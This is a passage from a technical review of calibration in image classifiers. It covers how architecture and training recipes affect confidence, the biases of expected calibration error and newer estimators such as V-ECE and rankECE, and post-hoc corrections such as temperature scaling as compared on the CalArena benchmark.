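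ConvNeXt may be less confident than ViT on average, although its accuracy is more than four points higher. If ConvNeXt is underconfident throughout and ViT is overconfident throughout, their average confidence would be 76.8% and 85.6% respectively, a gap of almost nine points.

Robustness scores that track changes in confidence have a further problem: as described earlier, rescaling the logits can increase the drop on one image and reduce it on another. Suppose two binary classifiers respond identically to a perturbation, except that the older one's logits are twice as large as they should be and the newer one's are half as large. The first column shows what both would output if they were well calibrated.

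| Calibrated network | Older, overconfident network | Newer, underconfident network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.90 | 0.997 to 0.988 (drop 0.009) | 0.813 to 0.750 (drop 0.063) |
| 0.60 to 0.55 | 0.692 to 0.599 (drop 0.093) | 0.551 to 0.525 (drop 0.025) |

The older network looks nearly seven times steadier than the newer one on the easy image (top row), but almost four times less steady on the hard image (bottom row). The two networks are equally robust by construction, so their ranking on a benchmark that averaged raw drops in confidence would depend on its mix of easy and hard images.

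If all networks were overconfident to the same degree, benchmarks could still use predicted probabilities, because the same distortion would apply to every network. The 2017 results might even have suggested a standard correction, such as dividing every network's logits by 1.5. That would improve ResNet-110's calibration but make ConvNeXt's underconfidence worse. The 2025 results are therefore a stronger reason for caution about predicted probabilities than the one Hendrycks and Dietterich cited.

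The older view that modern networks are much more overconfident than earlier ones is still common. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, a paper from July 2026, introduces its subject with this finding, though it also mentions that vision transformers are better calibrated. Networks like ConvNeXt, however, are underconfident.

### Architecture or training recipe

Hendrycks and Dietterich's argument against using predicted class probabilities requires only that models differ in calibration, whatever the cause. The cause matters to anyone using a benchmark to choose an architecture, because if calibration comes mostly from the training recipe, a ranking based on raw probabilities partly reflects differences in recipe.

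Minderer and colleagues think that architecture plays a major part in calibration. They ruled out model size and the amount of pretraining as full explanations, and the two best-calibrated families did not use convolution. But training recipes differ in more than the amount of data. In the same study, SimCLR was worse calibrated than BiT at a given accuracy, although both are ResNets. SimCLR first learned from images without labels, and the difference between the two families must come largely from training.

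ConvNeXt is convolutional, while BEiT and EVA are transformers, yet all three are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues contrast these newer networks with older ones of both types, the convolutional ResNet and the transformer ViT. So the direction of the error doesn't follow the divide between convolution and attention. The newer networks do share extensive pretraining and strong regularisation, meaning techniques such as label smoothing and image mixing that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely.

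Results for a single architecture also vary between studies. The smaller of Minderer and colleagues' two vision transformers had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. Hekler and colleagues' ViT had a similar error rate, 18.2%, but its ECE was 3.8%, or 2.1% after temperature scaling. Differences in training are a more likely cause than the number of bins, because using more bins tends to raise ECE, and Minderer and colleagues used more but got the lower figure.

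The comparison between ViT and ConvNeXt is just as unsettled. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that ConvNeXt was better calibrated than ViT on ImageNet when both had trained on labelled images, even without rescaling. Both were slightly underconfident, whereas versions trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to text, were overconfident. Because the direction of the error changed with the training method, the paper suggests that training data and objectives may matter more than architecture.

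Two measurements from 2026 help to compare the size of the two influences. *OA-CutMix* (2026) covers ResNets and DeiT, a vision transformer, trained from scratch with several ways of mixing images. These are average ECEs over six settings:

| Architecture | Training recipe | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Mixup | 12.18% |
| DeiT | Mixup | 6.03% |
| DeiT | CutMix | 8.75% |
| DeiT | OA-CutMix | 3.27% |

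When the models are all trained with mixup, calibration differs by about six percentage points between architectures. Correcting the labels that CutMix gives to its mixed images changes DeiT's calibration by about five and a half points, so the two effects are about equally large here. The ResNet average also covers a wide range, from 6% to almost 18% with mixup.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers*, trained modified versions of Swin and DeiT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using mixup, CutMix, label smoothing and an extra loss meant to improve calibration. The networks were still underconfident. Hekler and colleagues class Swin as a traditional design, so underconfidence isn't limited to new architectures. But all the networks were trained with the same recipe, and the modification lets each layer draw on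 the outputs of earlier ones, so the experiments can't isolate what caused the underconfidence.

### What happens when only the design changes

The closest thing to a test of architecture alone comes from neural architecture search, which looks for good network designs automatically. Researchers in this field have published large sets of networks trained under common settings. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used one such set to measure the calibration of 117,702 convolutional networks, made by training each of 39,234 designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken version of ImageNet.

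Architecture alone clearly affected calibration. On the shrunken ImageNet, widening the layers from 8 filters to 64 raised the ECE from about 3% to 8%, but on CIFAR-10 width had only a modest effect. Larger networks were worse calibrated on ImageNet, while on CIFAR-10 calibration worsened and then improved as the networks grew. Tao and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found a simpler pattern because they looked only at successful designs and ignored the many small networks that are both inaccurate and badly calibrated.

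A design that is well calibrated on one dataset may not be well calibrated on another. Kendall's rank correlation measures how closely two calibration rankings agree. It is 1 if they agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The rankings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had little correlation, although the pictures are of the same kind. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the rankings for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were negatively correlated. Eleven vision transformers gave similar results.

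Across thousands of convolutional designs, the ranking of networks by raw ECE on CIFAR-10 was also almost unrelated to their ranking after each was scaled with its best temperature. The reversal between ConvNeXt and ViT is therefore not limited to those two networks.

Medical images show the same dependence on the data. Hekler and colleagues took ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT networks that had already trained on ImageNet and retrained them, with one common procedure, for four tasks:

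| Images | Number of images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | 2 |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 4 |

On all four tasks, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, whereas on ImageNet, ConvNeXt's raw ECE was more than twice ViT's. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical images because it picks out local patterns and fine detail, but they didn't test this explanation. The breast collection is so small that its ECEs must be rough. Still, the consistent result across all four tasks is hard to dismiss, and it is a reason not to treat a calibration ranking from ImageNet as a property of the architectures.

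### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a useful case because researchers can apply it without changing a network's architecture. It is also relevant to robustness benchmarks because the networks being compared will often have been trained this way.

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compares each of 71 adversarially trained networks from a public leaderboard with a normally trained network of the same architecture. On clean images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained networks were generally less confident in both their correct and incorrect predictions. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that these networks are consistently less overconfident but not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

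Those two findings are compatible because Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong answers alone. Suppose a normally trained network is right on 94% of images, with an average confidence of 97% on those and 75% on the rest. An adversarially trained version is right on 90%, with an average confidence of 70% on those and 40% on the rest. By that definition, the second network is much less overconfident (40% against 75%). But its average confidence across all images is 67%, 23 points below its accuracy, while the first network's is within two points of its accuracy.

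Reducing the confidence of a slightly overconfident network can easily make it underconfident. This may be why adversarial training nearly doubled the calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images in experiments by Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues.

Grabinski and colleagues report an average ECE on CIFAR-10 of 67% for the normally trained networks and 19% for the adversarially trained ones, but these figures are hard to use. A network that is right on 94% of images can be overconfident by at most six points on average, so ordinary overconfidence in accurate networks can't produce an ECE of 67%. The comparison is also imperfectly controlled, because some of the adversarially trained networks had extra training data that their counterparts lacked.

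Two architectures were far less confident than all the others, with or without adversarial training. One normalises its internal signals and the weights of its last layer, and the other is an ensemble of three networks. Neither was better calibrated as a result, so an architecture can greatly change a network's confidence without making that confidence more reliable.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

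Hekler and colleagues say they didn't separate the possible causes of underconfidence. The networks they downloaded differed in architecture, pretraining data and training method all at once. *CalArena*, the large 2026 benchmark, doesn't separate these causes either, because its image results reuse predictions from earlier collections, including the one by Hekler and colleagues.

The missing experiment would train every architecture with every recipe. The smallest useful version would train a ResNet and a ViT on ImageNet, each once with a plain recipe and once with mixup, CutMix and label smoothing. If the recipe determines whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, both networks should be overconfident after plain training and underconfident after the other recipe. If the architecture determines it, each network should err in the same direction both times. The results could also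 be mixed, with label smoothing lowering one architecture's confidence much more than the other's, which only a crossed experiment would reveal.

A fuller experiment would add ConvNeXt and Swin, and train each architecture with every on/off combination of label smoothing, image mixing and large-scale pretraining, from three random starting points each. With four architectures, this would take 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 96 training runs. For each run, the researchers would record the best temperature, which shows the direction and size of the confidence error, and the ECE after scaling, which shows the error that remains.

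They would also need to compare networks of similar accuracy, since a network that makes fewer errors has less room to be overconfident. Training several sizes of each architecture would help, but would take more computation. A training recipe that suits a transformer may suit a ResNet badly, so they could run the experiment twice, once with identical settings and once with settings tuned separately for each architecture. They would also have to test the networks on at least one collection besides ImageNet, preferably a medical one, because the rankings in Tao and colleagues' study carried over poorly between collections.

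## Whether calibration can be measured well enough to compare models

Anyone who rescales probabilities before comparing networks has to check that the rescaling worked, and a benchmark that rewards well-calibrated confidence has to score calibration. Researchers mostly use expected calibration error (ECE) for both, and the evidence that architectures differ in calibration also consists largely of ECE values. But ECE is an estimate that can be too low, because errors within a bin can cancel, or too high, because it counts random noise as miscalibration.

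### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.8 to 0.9. Half its predictions have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and are right 78% of the time. In each half, confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points. But the bin's average confidence and its accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the expected calibration error (ECE).

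Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, averaging within bins can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. For any set of bins, they construct data on which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Narrower bins hide less of the calibration error. Kumar and colleagues corrected the confidence of VGG16, a convolutional network, with a method closely related to temperature scaling, then measured the remaining error on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but from narrower bins they conclude that the true error was at least twice that.

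No number of bins solves the problem completely. According to a theorem in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026), however large the sample, any formula for estimating the squared calibration error has some set of data for which its average result is wrong by at least $c(1-c)/2$. Here $c$ is a confidence inside the range the model uses. At $c = 0.5$, the bound is 0.125.

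Calibration is hard to measure because there is usually only one prediction, either right or wrong, at each exact confidence. Estimators therefore have to use predictions with similar confidence, which only works if accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence. Chatterjee and Barber think it usually does for real classifiers.

### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Now take a perfectly calibrated network and a bin of 100 predictions, all at 70% confidence. On average 70 will be right, but 66 or 75 would be unremarkable. The accuracy in the bin has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, and its average distance from 70%, in whichever direction, is about

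$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.037.$$

ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so a bin with 66 right answers and a bin with 74 each add to the error instead of cancelling. If all the bins were like this one, the network would have an average ECE of 3.7%, although its true error is zero. With 1,000 predictions per bin the figure is still 1.2%. It also depends on the accuracy:

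| Accuracy and confidence | ECE with 100 predictions per bin | ECE with 1,000 per bin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| 70% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

All three networks are perfectly calibrated, yet the most accurate one appears to be the best calibrated. Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each, which makes the estimate noisier. When ECE rises with the number of bins, the increase may therefore come from real calibration errors that fewer bins had hidden, or from this added noise.

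### A bias that depends on accuracy

Minderer and colleagues work out how large this bias is for the squared gap. In a bin with $n_i$ predictions, let $C$ be the confidence and let $A$ be 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the squared gap in the sample exceeds the true squared gap by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr).$$

The first term matters most. It equals $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ when a share $\alpha$ of the decisions is right, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%. The covariance also helps better networks, because it is positive when right decisions within the bin have higher confidence than wrong ones. This effect is small in a narrow bin, since confidences there can't differ by more than the bin's width.

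The bias can reverse a conclusion. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for BiT networks that differed in size and training, each at its best temperature. The points lay close to a straight line, but the line sloped up or down depending on the number of bins. The more accurate networks looked worse calibrated with few bins, but the less accurate ones did with many bins, because noise inflated their ECEs more.

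Adding up the noise over all the bins gives a useful ceiling. For a perfectly calibrated network with accuracy $a$, tested on $n$ images with $M$ bins, the average ECE is at most about

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)\,M}{n}}.$$

Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins and 40,000 images. The smaller, less accurate of their two vision transformers has an ECE of 1.0% and a ceiling of 1.6%, so its ECE could be entirely noise. The larger one has an ECE of 1.7% and a ceiling of 1.3%, so its ECE probably includes some real error. The bias can't explain why the larger network looks worse calibrated, because it favours that network.

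Researchers can also simulate the noise with consistency resampling, which Lane describes. The method draws a new sample of the network's confidences, then randomly marks each prediction right or wrong with the probability given by an assumed calibration curve. If the curve is the diagonal of the reliability diagram, the resulting ECEs show what a perfectly calibrated network would score. Lane says tests for a difference between two models are much rarer than tests of a single model, because it is hard to work out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

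### Changing the bins

Lane counts 82 measures of calibration, and researchers have proposed about ten new ones a year since 2017. Many of them are meant to fix flaws in expected calibration error (ECE).

The maximum calibration error replaces the average gap with the largest one:

$$\text{MCE} = \max_m \bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, is 0.233 for the ten invented predictions that had an ECE of 0.16. It is meant for uses in which one badly wrong range of confidence would be dangerous, however few predictions fall there. But it is even more sensitive to noise than ECE. With 15 bins like the one in the 70% example, the largest gap would typically be about nine percentage points even if the network were perfectly calibrated.

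Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that most of a network's confidences lie near 1, so with bins of equal width, one or two bins usually account for most of the ECE. They ranked correction methods using between 10 and 50 bins, and found that the rankings changed much less with equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) also found that equal-mass bins give less biased estimates of calibration error.

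Another repair is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Kumar and colleagues take their debiased estimator of the squared error from meteorology:

$$\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m| - 1}\right]$$

In the 70% example, the squared gap and the noise term subtracted from it both average 0.0021, so the corrected estimate averages zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of predictions the corrected estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the number the ordinary estimator needs grows with the number of bins. Subtracting the noise does not correct for errors that cancel within a bin.

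### Counting more of the probabilities

ECE checks only the highest probability, whereas class-wise measures check the probabilities of every class. The version that Nixon and colleagues call static calibration error bins the probabilities of each class separately and averages over the $K$ classes:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b} \frac{n_{bk}}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b,k) - \text{conf}(b,k)\bigr|$$

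Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of images whose probability for class $k$ falls in bin $b$, $\text{acc}(b,k)$ is the share of those images that belong to class $k$, and $\text{conf}(b,k)$ is their average probability for that class. Because each class is binned separately, overconfidence about cats can no longer cancel underconfidence about dogs.

Separating the classes can change which method looks best. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy that held-out predictions in the same bin achieved. On ImageNet they tried one correction for all classes and a separate correction for each class:

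| Probabilities | ECE | ECE computed class by class |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6.7% | 22.4% |
| One correction for all classes | 1.5% | 18.1% |
| Separate correction for each class | 8.3% | 15.6% |

The separate corrections were worse than no correction by ordinary ECE, but the best of the three by the class-by-class version. Noise probably inflates the right-hand column, since with 1,000 classes each class has few images. Even so, it is striking that whether a correction appears to help at all depends on which measure is used.

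Full calibration, which covers all the class probabilities together, is even harder to measure because the bins would have to divide a space with almost as many dimensions as there are classes. For ImageNet, nearly every bin would be empty.

Near-zero probabilities dominate the average in class-wise measures on ImageNet, because a network gives each photograph 1,000 probabilities and most are almost zero. The thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) therefore drops every probability below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001 and puts the rest into equal-mass bins, class by class. It combines most of the repairs to earlier measures.

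Ashukha and colleagues tested TACE on ensembles of a VGG network on CIFAR-100, each at its best temperature, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the threshold and the number of bins. TACE also remains biased in theory, by an amount that differs between models. They consider it useful for studying one model but not for comparing several.

They also warn that a model can minimise ECE-like scores by giving every class the same probability. For example, dividing all the logits by a huge number makes the probabilities almost equal and can lower the static calibration error. If a test set has equally many images of each of 1,000 classes, each class's probability of about 0.001 would match its frequency, and the score would be almost zero. Top-class ECE would detect this, because confidence would fall to about 0.001 while accuracy stayed the same.

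Kernel methods estimate the accuracy at each confidence from all the other predictions, giving more weight to those with similar confidence. This removes the arbitrary edges between bins, but someone still has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance, and that choice has much the same effect as bin width. Smooth ECE, one such method, automatically sets the smoothing distance equal to the calibration error that results from it.

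### Calibration error and refinement error

A proper scoring rule needs no bins, but it combines calibration error with refinement error, the loss from failing to tell the classes apart. For the Brier score with two classes, if $p$ is the probability the network gives to "cat" and $q$ is the share of cats among the pictures that receive it, the split is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p - q)^2\bigr]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[q(1-q)\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

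Suppose that half of 100 pictures show cats. One network gives 50 pictures a 90% chance of showing a cat, and 35 of them do. It gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 15 of them show cats. A second network splits the pictures into the same two groups but reports 70% and 30%. A third model reports 50% for every picture.

| | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold network | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
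| Modest network | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Guesser | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The bold network and the guesser have the same Brier score for opposite reasons. A single correction would make the bold network the better of the two, but the Brier score doesn't show this. ECE would rank the guesser first, because its ECE is zero and the bold network's is 0.20.

*CalArena* uses this split to compare corrections without measuring calibration. Changing a network's probabilities after training can't reduce its refinement error, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration. The benchmark ranks corrections by that improvement and reports ECE only as a diagnostic, because binned ECE favours corrections that also use bins. Nixon and colleagues found a similar effect on ImageNet when they chose temperatures to minimise various calibration measures. When ECE was computed with equal-width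 bins, it averaged 3.2% for temperatures chosen using equal-width measures and 4.8% for those chosen using equal-mass measures. The ranking in *CalArena* works only for corrections to the same network, because different networks have different refinement errors.

### Measuring calibration by correcting it

Correcting the bold network's probabilities lowers its Brier score by 0.08, which is exactly its calibration error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses this improvement to estimate calibration error. The method divides the test predictions into five parts, fits a correction on four of them, and scores the original and corrected probabilities on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been scored. An imperfect correction leaves some error in place, so the estimate is too low on average.

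With the Brier score this gives the squared error. ECE uses absolute gaps, and Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper scoring rule has absolute gaps as its calibration part, so they let the rule depend on the prediction. For each prediction, their method subtracts the probability from the outcome (1 if the class is right, 0 if not). It keeps the sign of the difference if the correction raises the probability and reverses it if the correction lowers it. The average of these numbers estimates the absolute error.

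For the pictures that the bold network calls 90% likely to be cats, the outcome minus the probability averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. The correction lowers these probabilities, so the sign changes and the estimate is 0.2, the true gap. The correction only has to move the probabilities in the right direction. If it moved both a quarter of the way, to 85% and 15%, the estimate would still be 0.2, whereas the Brier version would give only 0.035 of the 0.08.

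ECE goes wrong because each bin's sign is in effect set from that bin's own results, so noise always adds to the estimate. V-ECE takes the sign from other predictions, which makes noise as likely to lower the estimate as to raise it.

Testing an estimator requires data whose true calibration error is known. Berta and colleagues learned realistic calibration curves from the predictions of real classifiers, then drew new labels from those curves. They did this for 176 two-class and 168 multi-class classifiers, all for tabular data rather than images. In the two-class tests, the V-ECE estimate was typically 84% of the true absolute error. ECE with 15 equal-width bins was typically a third too high, and a kernel estimator gave more than twice the true error. In the multi-class tests, V-ECE was the most accurate estimator, at about 70% of the true absolute error. Its estimates of squared error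 were less than half the true value in both settings.

The most accurate estimator is not always the best at ranking models. On two-class tasks, smooth ECE ranked the eight classifiers for each dataset more accurately than V-ECE did, although it usually overestimated their calibration errors. Berta and colleagues explain that an overestimate shared by all the models doesn't affect their order. The bias was not shared equally among the BiT networks, because their accuracies differed too much. With more than two classes, V-ECE ranked the models best.

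Unlike ECE, V-ECE can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence, by adding up the gaps in each direction on their own.

### Comparing neighbouring predictions

Chatterjee and Barber's estimator, rankECE, needs no bins and no correction. It sorts the $n$ predictions by confidence, takes each outcome minus its confidence, and multiplies each of these differences by the next one in the list:

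$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1})$$

Neighbours in the list have nearly the same confidence but independent outcomes, so the products average to zero if the network is calibrated. At 70% confidence, a right decision gives a difference of 0.3 and a wrong one −0.7. The product for two neighbours is 0.09 if both are right, −0.21 if only one is, and 0.49 if neither is. With an accuracy of 70%, these cases have probabilities of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, and the average is zero. If the accuracy is 60%, the average is 0.01, the square of the ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

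The average of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error, and with at least four predictions it is zero only for a calibrated model. A binned estimate has neither property in practice. Chatterjee and Barber show that for a calibrated model with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, the binned squared error averages about $M/(6n)$, where $M$ is the number of bins and $n$ the number of predictions. With 100 bins and 10,000 predictions that is 0.0017, equivalent to a gap of four percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

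The estimator can also detect errors that change direction quickly. In one constructed example, the model's predictions switch back and forth 25 times across their range between 20 percentage points too high and 20 too low. The true squared error is 0.04. An estimate with ten bins would show at most 0.016 of it, while rankECE with 10,000 predictions would average at least 0.038.

They also compared calibration estimates on four language models that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive. They used samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews and treated a debiased estimate from 50,000 reviews as the true value. Overall, RankECE was closer to that value than the binned estimates were. Ten bins worked well for two of the models and less well for the other two, so the right number of bins depended on the model.

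Chatterjee and Barber treat only two outcomes, but top-class calibration fits that form if each prediction is scored as right or wrong. Random error is a bigger obstacle. By their formula, the standard error for a calibrated model with 10,000 predictions near 70% confidence is 0.0021, while a true gap of two percentage points adds only 0.0004 to the squared error. So although rankECE avoids systematic bias, it couldn't detect differences of a point or two between image classifiers.

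### Findings that survive a change of measure

Different measures of calibration often rank similar networks differently. Nixon and colleagues ranked ten networks of the same architecture by many versions of calibration error. The average rank correlation between versions was between 0.43 and 0.62 on CIFAR-10, but only between 0.11 and 0.35 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the networks probably differed little in calibration.

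Comparisons between model families depend less on how calibration is measured. Minderer and colleagues repeated their analysis with different numbers and kinds of bins, class-wise versions of ECE, log-likelihood and the Brier score. The ranking by ECE alone sometimes changed, for example among the BiT networks. Within that family, even whether ECE rose or fell with accuracy depended on the number of bins. But the networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and calibration mostly stayed the same, and they usually included the largest ViT and MLP-Mixer networks. Minderer and colleagues therefore recommend looking at accuracy and calibration together.

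Large differences in ECE are also reliable. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, and CIFAR-100 has 10,000 test images, so noise can account for at most about 1.5 percentage points of ECE. The gap between ResNet-110 (16.53%) and LeNet-5 (4.85%) is far larger. After temperature scaling, their ECEs were 1.26% and 2.02%, close enough that noise could explain which was lower.

ImageNet's 50,000 validation images allow finer comparisons. With 15 bins, the ceiling on noise in ECE is about 0.6 points for a network with 80% accuracy. The raw ECEs of ViT (3.8%) and ConvNeXt (9.4%) differ by much more than that, but after temperature scaling they differ by only half a point. The evidence that scaling removed most of the difference is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reversed the order. The argument for leaving probabilities out of ImageNet-P depends only on the large raw differences, but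 a leaderboard that ranked rescaled networks by ECE would depend on differences about as small as the noise.

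## Whether the remedies work, and whether they survive corrupted data

Rescaling networks before comparing them makes sense only if it improves their probabilities on the test images. It usually does on clean photographs, as long as it doesn't change which classes the networks predict. On heavily corrupted photographs, rescaling fitted on clean ones can improve one network's probabilities and worsen another's.

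### Corrections that adjust more than one number

Other post-hoc methods adjust more than the single number used in temperature scaling. In histogram binning, for instance, if 40 held-out predictions have confidences between 0.8 and 0.9 and 28 of them are right, every later confidence in that range becomes 0.70.

Isotonic regression fits its bins to the data. It finds the step function that never decreases as confidence rises and has the smallest squared error against the outcomes. Suppose five held-out predictions have confidences 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so the method averages them, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. It now maps a confidence of 0.95 to a probability of 1 because just two predictions were right, and a single later mistake at that confidence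 makes the log loss infinite.

Platt scaling, which John Platt devised in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, fits a smooth curve. With two classes and a raw score $z$ for "cat", the corrected probability of a cat is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(az + b))}$$

and the method picks $a$ and $b$ to minimise the log loss on held-out data. With $b = 0$ this is temperature scaling at $T = 1/a$. The offset $b$ is what can change decisions. At $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a picture with a raw score of 0.3 goes from a 57% chance of being a cat to 45%, so the decision becomes "dog".

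Vector and matrix scaling extend Platt's idea to $K$ classes. Vector scaling replaces each logit $z_k$ with $a_k z_k + b_k$, so every class gets its own scale and offset. Matrix scaling replaces the logit vector $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix, so the logit for "dog" can affect the corrected logit for "cat". For 100 classes, vector scaling fits 200 parameters and matrix scaling fits 10,100. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, matrix scaling fits just over a million.

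Binning and isotonic regression usually handle many classes one at a time, as "cat or not", "dog or not" and so on, and then divide the results by their total so that they sum to 1. This too can change decisions. Suppose a network gives a picture probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.41 for dog and 0.14 for fox. Among held-out pictures with a similar probability for cat, 40% were cats. The corresponding shares for dog and fox were 48% and 12%. The corrected probabilities are therefore 0.40, 0.48 and 0.12, which changes the predicted class from cat to dog.

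That may well be an improvement for the network's users, but it is a nuisance for a benchmark, because the organisers would be scoring decisions that the entrant's network never made. Binning would also spoil any score based on small changes in confidence. With bins a tenth wide, a fall from 0.89 to 0.81 would disappear, while a fall from 0.81 to 0.79 would show up as a jump from one bin's accuracy to the next.

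### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues tried these methods on image and text classifiers. Here are their results for ResNet-110 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with 5,000 held-out images for fitting the corrections:

| Correction | ECE | Error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.53% | 27.83% | 1.50 |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% | 1.44 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% | 1.21 |
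| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% | 1.04 |
| Vector scaling | 1.32% | 27.82% | 1.05 |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% | 2.56 |

Matrix scaling made calibration worse on CIFAR-100. It had twice as many parameters as images to fit them on, so it overfit those 5,000 images. On CIFAR-10, where it has only 110 parameters, it lowered the same architecture's ECE from 4.6% to 1.0%. On ImageNet it failed to converge.

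Histogram binning removes most of the calibration error, but it also adds seven misclassifications per hundred images, which ECE does not show. The loss of accuracy was much greater on ImageNet, where ResNet-152's ECE fell from 5.48% to 4.36% while its error rate rose from 22.3% to 48.1%.

Vector scaling could have scaled each of the 100 classes differently, but the scaling factors it learned were nearly equal, so its correction was almost the same as temperature scaling's. Guo and colleagues conclude that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". If so, a benchmark organiser loses little by adjusting one number per network, as temperature scaling does, instead of each class separately.

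They also write that temperature scaling beat all other methods on the vision tasks, which slightly overstates their results. It had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image experiments. In the other five it was at most about 0.6 percentage points behind, a difference that could easily be noise in the ECE.

### CalArena

Those experiments covered one generation of networks and evaluated the corrections mainly by ECE. *CalArena*, the 2026 benchmark, includes 1,791 experiments, each pairing one model with one dataset, and evaluates corrections mainly by how much they improve the Brier score.

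These are average results for some of the methods. The first two columns of figures cover 20 experiments on six image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two medical ones. The last two columns cover eight ImageNet networks. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Correction | Brier improvement, six collections | Accuracy change | Brier improvement, ImageNet | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
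| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | +0.83 | too slow to run | |
| Vector scaling | 0.048 | +0.62 | 0.000 | −0.11 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.042 | +0.16 | −0.015 | −1.01 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Histogram binning, equal-width | 0.003 | −0.62 | −0.110 | −6.02 |
| Histogram binning, equal-mass | −0.051 | −10.92 | −0.651 | −73.73 |
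| Matrix scaling | −0.101 | −4.39 | too slow to run | |

Temperature scaling's average improvement ranks 8th of 20 entries on the six collections (one entry is the uncorrected network) and 3rd of 10 on ImageNet. So it is no longer the best method, but it is a safe one.

Nearly all the methods that beat it on the six collections fit more parameters. Structured matrix scaling has as many parameters as plain matrix scaling, which came last, but it penalises large adjustments, with a penalty that depends on the number of images and classes. In the benchmark, methods that fit smooth curves generally do better than those that fit step functions. Centered isotonic regression, which joins the steps with sloping lines, does better than ordinary isotonic regression on most of the collections, including ImageNet.

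Equal-mass binning improved the ECE on ImageNet by 2.8 percentage points but ruined the classifier's accuracy. The method uses ten bins for each class, so the top bin for "cat" holds the tenth of all images with the highest predicted probability of a cat. Only one ImageNet image in 1,000 belongs to any given class, so even if every cat landed in the top bin, cats would make up just 1% of it. The corrected probability of a cat therefore can't go much above 1%. An average image is in the top bin of 100 classes, and all of them now have about the same probability. Which class ranks first then depends mostly on which happened to have a few more held-out images.

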